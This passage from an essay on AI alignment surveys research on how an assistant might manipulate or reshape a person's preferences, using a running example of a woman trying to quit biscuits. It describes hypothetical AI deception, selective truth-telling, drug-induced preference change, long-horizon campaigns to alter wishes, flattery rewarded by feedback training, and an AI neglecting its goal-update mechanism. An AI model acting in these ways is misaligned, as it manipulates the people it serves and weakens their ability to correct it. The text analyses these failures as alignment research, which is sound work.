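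Indifference removes the motive for manipulation, but it also leaves the assistant with no motive to get the right answer, so it would ask in the evening if that were slightly more convenient. Designers could add a preference for learning. The assistant would then no longer be exactly indifferent, although Armstrong expects that they could estimate by how much. An indifferent AI would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. An assistant about to switch from "continue" to "stop" might sign Mara up for ten years of biscuit deliveries because the first box came with a free packet. It might also fail to maintain the mechanism that updates its goals, or build other programs that lack it.

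### Telling manipulation from honest persuasion

Suppose the assistant tells Mara one evening that biscuits are less bad for her than she thinks, and she drops her resolution. If the statement was false and the assistant had the correct information, it deceived her, and someone could establish this from the assistant's records alone. But the assistant could also mislead her by selecting true statements, or influence her without stating anything, by asking her at a convenient hour. Judging these cases requires knowing something about how the influence affected her.

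In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann offer a criterion for when an AI overrides a person's reward function. Given a decomposition that fits her policy, the AI does this when it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret by that reward function, meaning she does much worse by it than she could have. For example, a manipulative advertisement gets her to buy something she doesn't want, while an informative one helps her get what she wants.

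The words "given a decomposition" are essential, because what a person does when someone has manipulated her is also part of her policy. Suppose an AI could give Mara a drug that made her devote herself to collecting stamps. At least three accounts fit everything she does:

| Planner | Reward function | Did the drug override her preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational with or without the drug | Values stamps once she has taken the drug | No, she is getting what she wants |
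| Rational without the drug, and under its control with it | Happens to value stamps once she has taken the drug | No, by coincidence |
| Rational without the drug, and under its control with it | The same as before the drug | Yes |

Most people would choose the third account, but full black-box access gives an AI no reason to prefer it. The same problem arises without drugs. In the lapse story, the assistant overrides Mara's preferences if it leaves the tin open in the evening, because this leads her to do what she wants to avoid. In the liking story, leaving the tin open helps her, and locking it would be the action with regret.

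White-box access would show whether the assistant's remark changed the part of her brain that responds to evidence about sugar or acted only on component B. An investigator would need labels to conclude that the first was a change of belief and the second a direct interference with a wish. With structured white-box access, which provides those labels, the investigator could establish that an accurate remark had corrected a false belief, an especially clear case of honest persuasion.

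Correct labels would still leave some cases undecided. A music teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, but few people call that manipulation. The regret criterion doesn't settle such cases either, because Armstrong and Mindermann find no natural baseline for it. If Mara is not perfectly rational, an AI that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function. In the lapse story, an implant that forced her to keep every resolution would pass the test, and leaving her brain alone would fail it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

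An AI that is nearly certain of someone's preferences might still override them. Suppose it is 99% sure that the drug would leave Mara's reward function unchanged, and sees a 1% chance that she would come to value what the drug makes her pursue. Leaving her alone is worth 4. The AI finds a pursuit that would be worth 10 if she valued it and that lowers her original reward only to 3.95. Giving her the drug then has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 3.95, or about 4.01. Because the AI can search every possible pursuit for one that gives the drug a higher expected value than leaving her alone, a small doubt about her preferences may be enough.

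### When the preferences themselves change

So far, the assistant could treat Mara's reward function as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluations depend on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. They count the AI as influencing her if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

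The paper's opening example is close to Mara's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might discover that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

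Whether changing a person's preferences earns the AI more reward depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose Mara's assistant gets a reward of 4 a month for serving "stop". If it instead spends a month talking her out of her worries, it gets nothing that month, but she is then content to continue and it gets 10 a month. Serving her wish earns more over one month (4 against 0), but changing it earns more over two (10 against 8), and the gap then grows by 6 every month. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the long-run average reward is higher afterward.

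Making a system plan less far ahead does not solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, which attracts people now but makes them trust the system less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short horizon prevents slow campaigns to change someone, but it also leaves out the long-term losses that would make the system stop using clickbait.

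### Whose preferences should count

If Mara's preferences change, an AI that tries to satisfy them needs a way to choose which ones to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI gains even more this way, because her earlier views count for nothing |
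| The person at the start | The AI may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her develop beyond that, and may still steer her |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her preferences on their natural course | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The AI may still use tricks that work at once, and is less capable |
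| One version of her that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick, and the AI may still steer her away from that version |
| Every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | The AI may have to do nothing |

They argue that, given certain simplifications, existing methods already resemble some of these answers. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time rely on the person's preferences at each moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly collects judgements after people have read an answer, which is closer to relying on their preferences at the end. It therefore rewards flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information if these improve the final verdict.

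Judging an AI by a person's initial preferences doesn't stop it from changing those preferences, though this standard looks the safest because the AI gets no credit for satisfying preferences it has created. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences and leaving him miserable.

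The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows an AI to influence someone only if every reward function she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the plans that pass this test, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for one version of her without making it worse for another. A tutor could teach algebra to a pupil who doesn't mind the lessons now and will be glad of them later. Mara's assistant could not lock her tin, because the Mara who wants to keep eating biscuits would object. If the tin is normally open, doing nothing leaves the biscuits within reach, which suits that Mara better than the one who wants to stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule risks privileging inaction, and say that when it permits nothing, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

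More access to the person wouldn't remove the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues find no neat answer even when they assume that the AI knows every reward function a person could have and how each of its actions would change them, which is more than structured white-box access to her present mechanism provides. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates this at −100 beforehand and would rate further conspiracies at +100 afterwards, so an AI that adds up his evaluations finds a net gain from the third step. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise and would come to love it, and then many would side with his later self. Distinguishing the two cases takes a judgement about which changes are good for people, which can't be read off the numbers.

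### Limiting how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so developers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If choosing has this effect, even an assistant that only asks Mara to choose may strengthen whichever wish she acts on.

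One proposal divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Under this proposal, an AI should improve a person's well-being only within five limits. It should not set the layers against one another, and it should lead to a result she would endorse at the end. It should also keep its influence on her preferences small, not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

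The limit on influence is the most concrete of these. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences Mara would be expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The AI must keep every Δ(*t*) below one maximum and their sum below another. This would rule out a month-long campaign against Mara's resolution. It would also rule out a single accurate conversation that changed her mind completely, because Δ(*t*) measures the size of a change and not how the AI produced it. The limit on false beliefs partly makes up for this, but an assistant could comply with both limits and still shift her preferences slightly by carefully selecting which truths to tell her.

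The limits also depend on one another. An AI that has shaped a person, as Alice's assistant did, can easily obtain that person's endorsement at the end, so the limit on endorsement is only as strong as the limit on influence. The limit on influence depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some contexts and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works poorly when a person's existing course involves something like addiction, and that the framework needs further normative commitments about which changes are improvements.

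Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring the distance by comparing the choices a person would make in a fixed situation with and without the AI. Suppose that after a month with the assistant, Mara leaves the biscuits alone even when the tin is open. Her choices have changed completely, so the measure would record a large influence on her preferences. That would be right in the liking story but wrong in the lapse story, where she wanted to stop all along and the assistant has changed only her planner.
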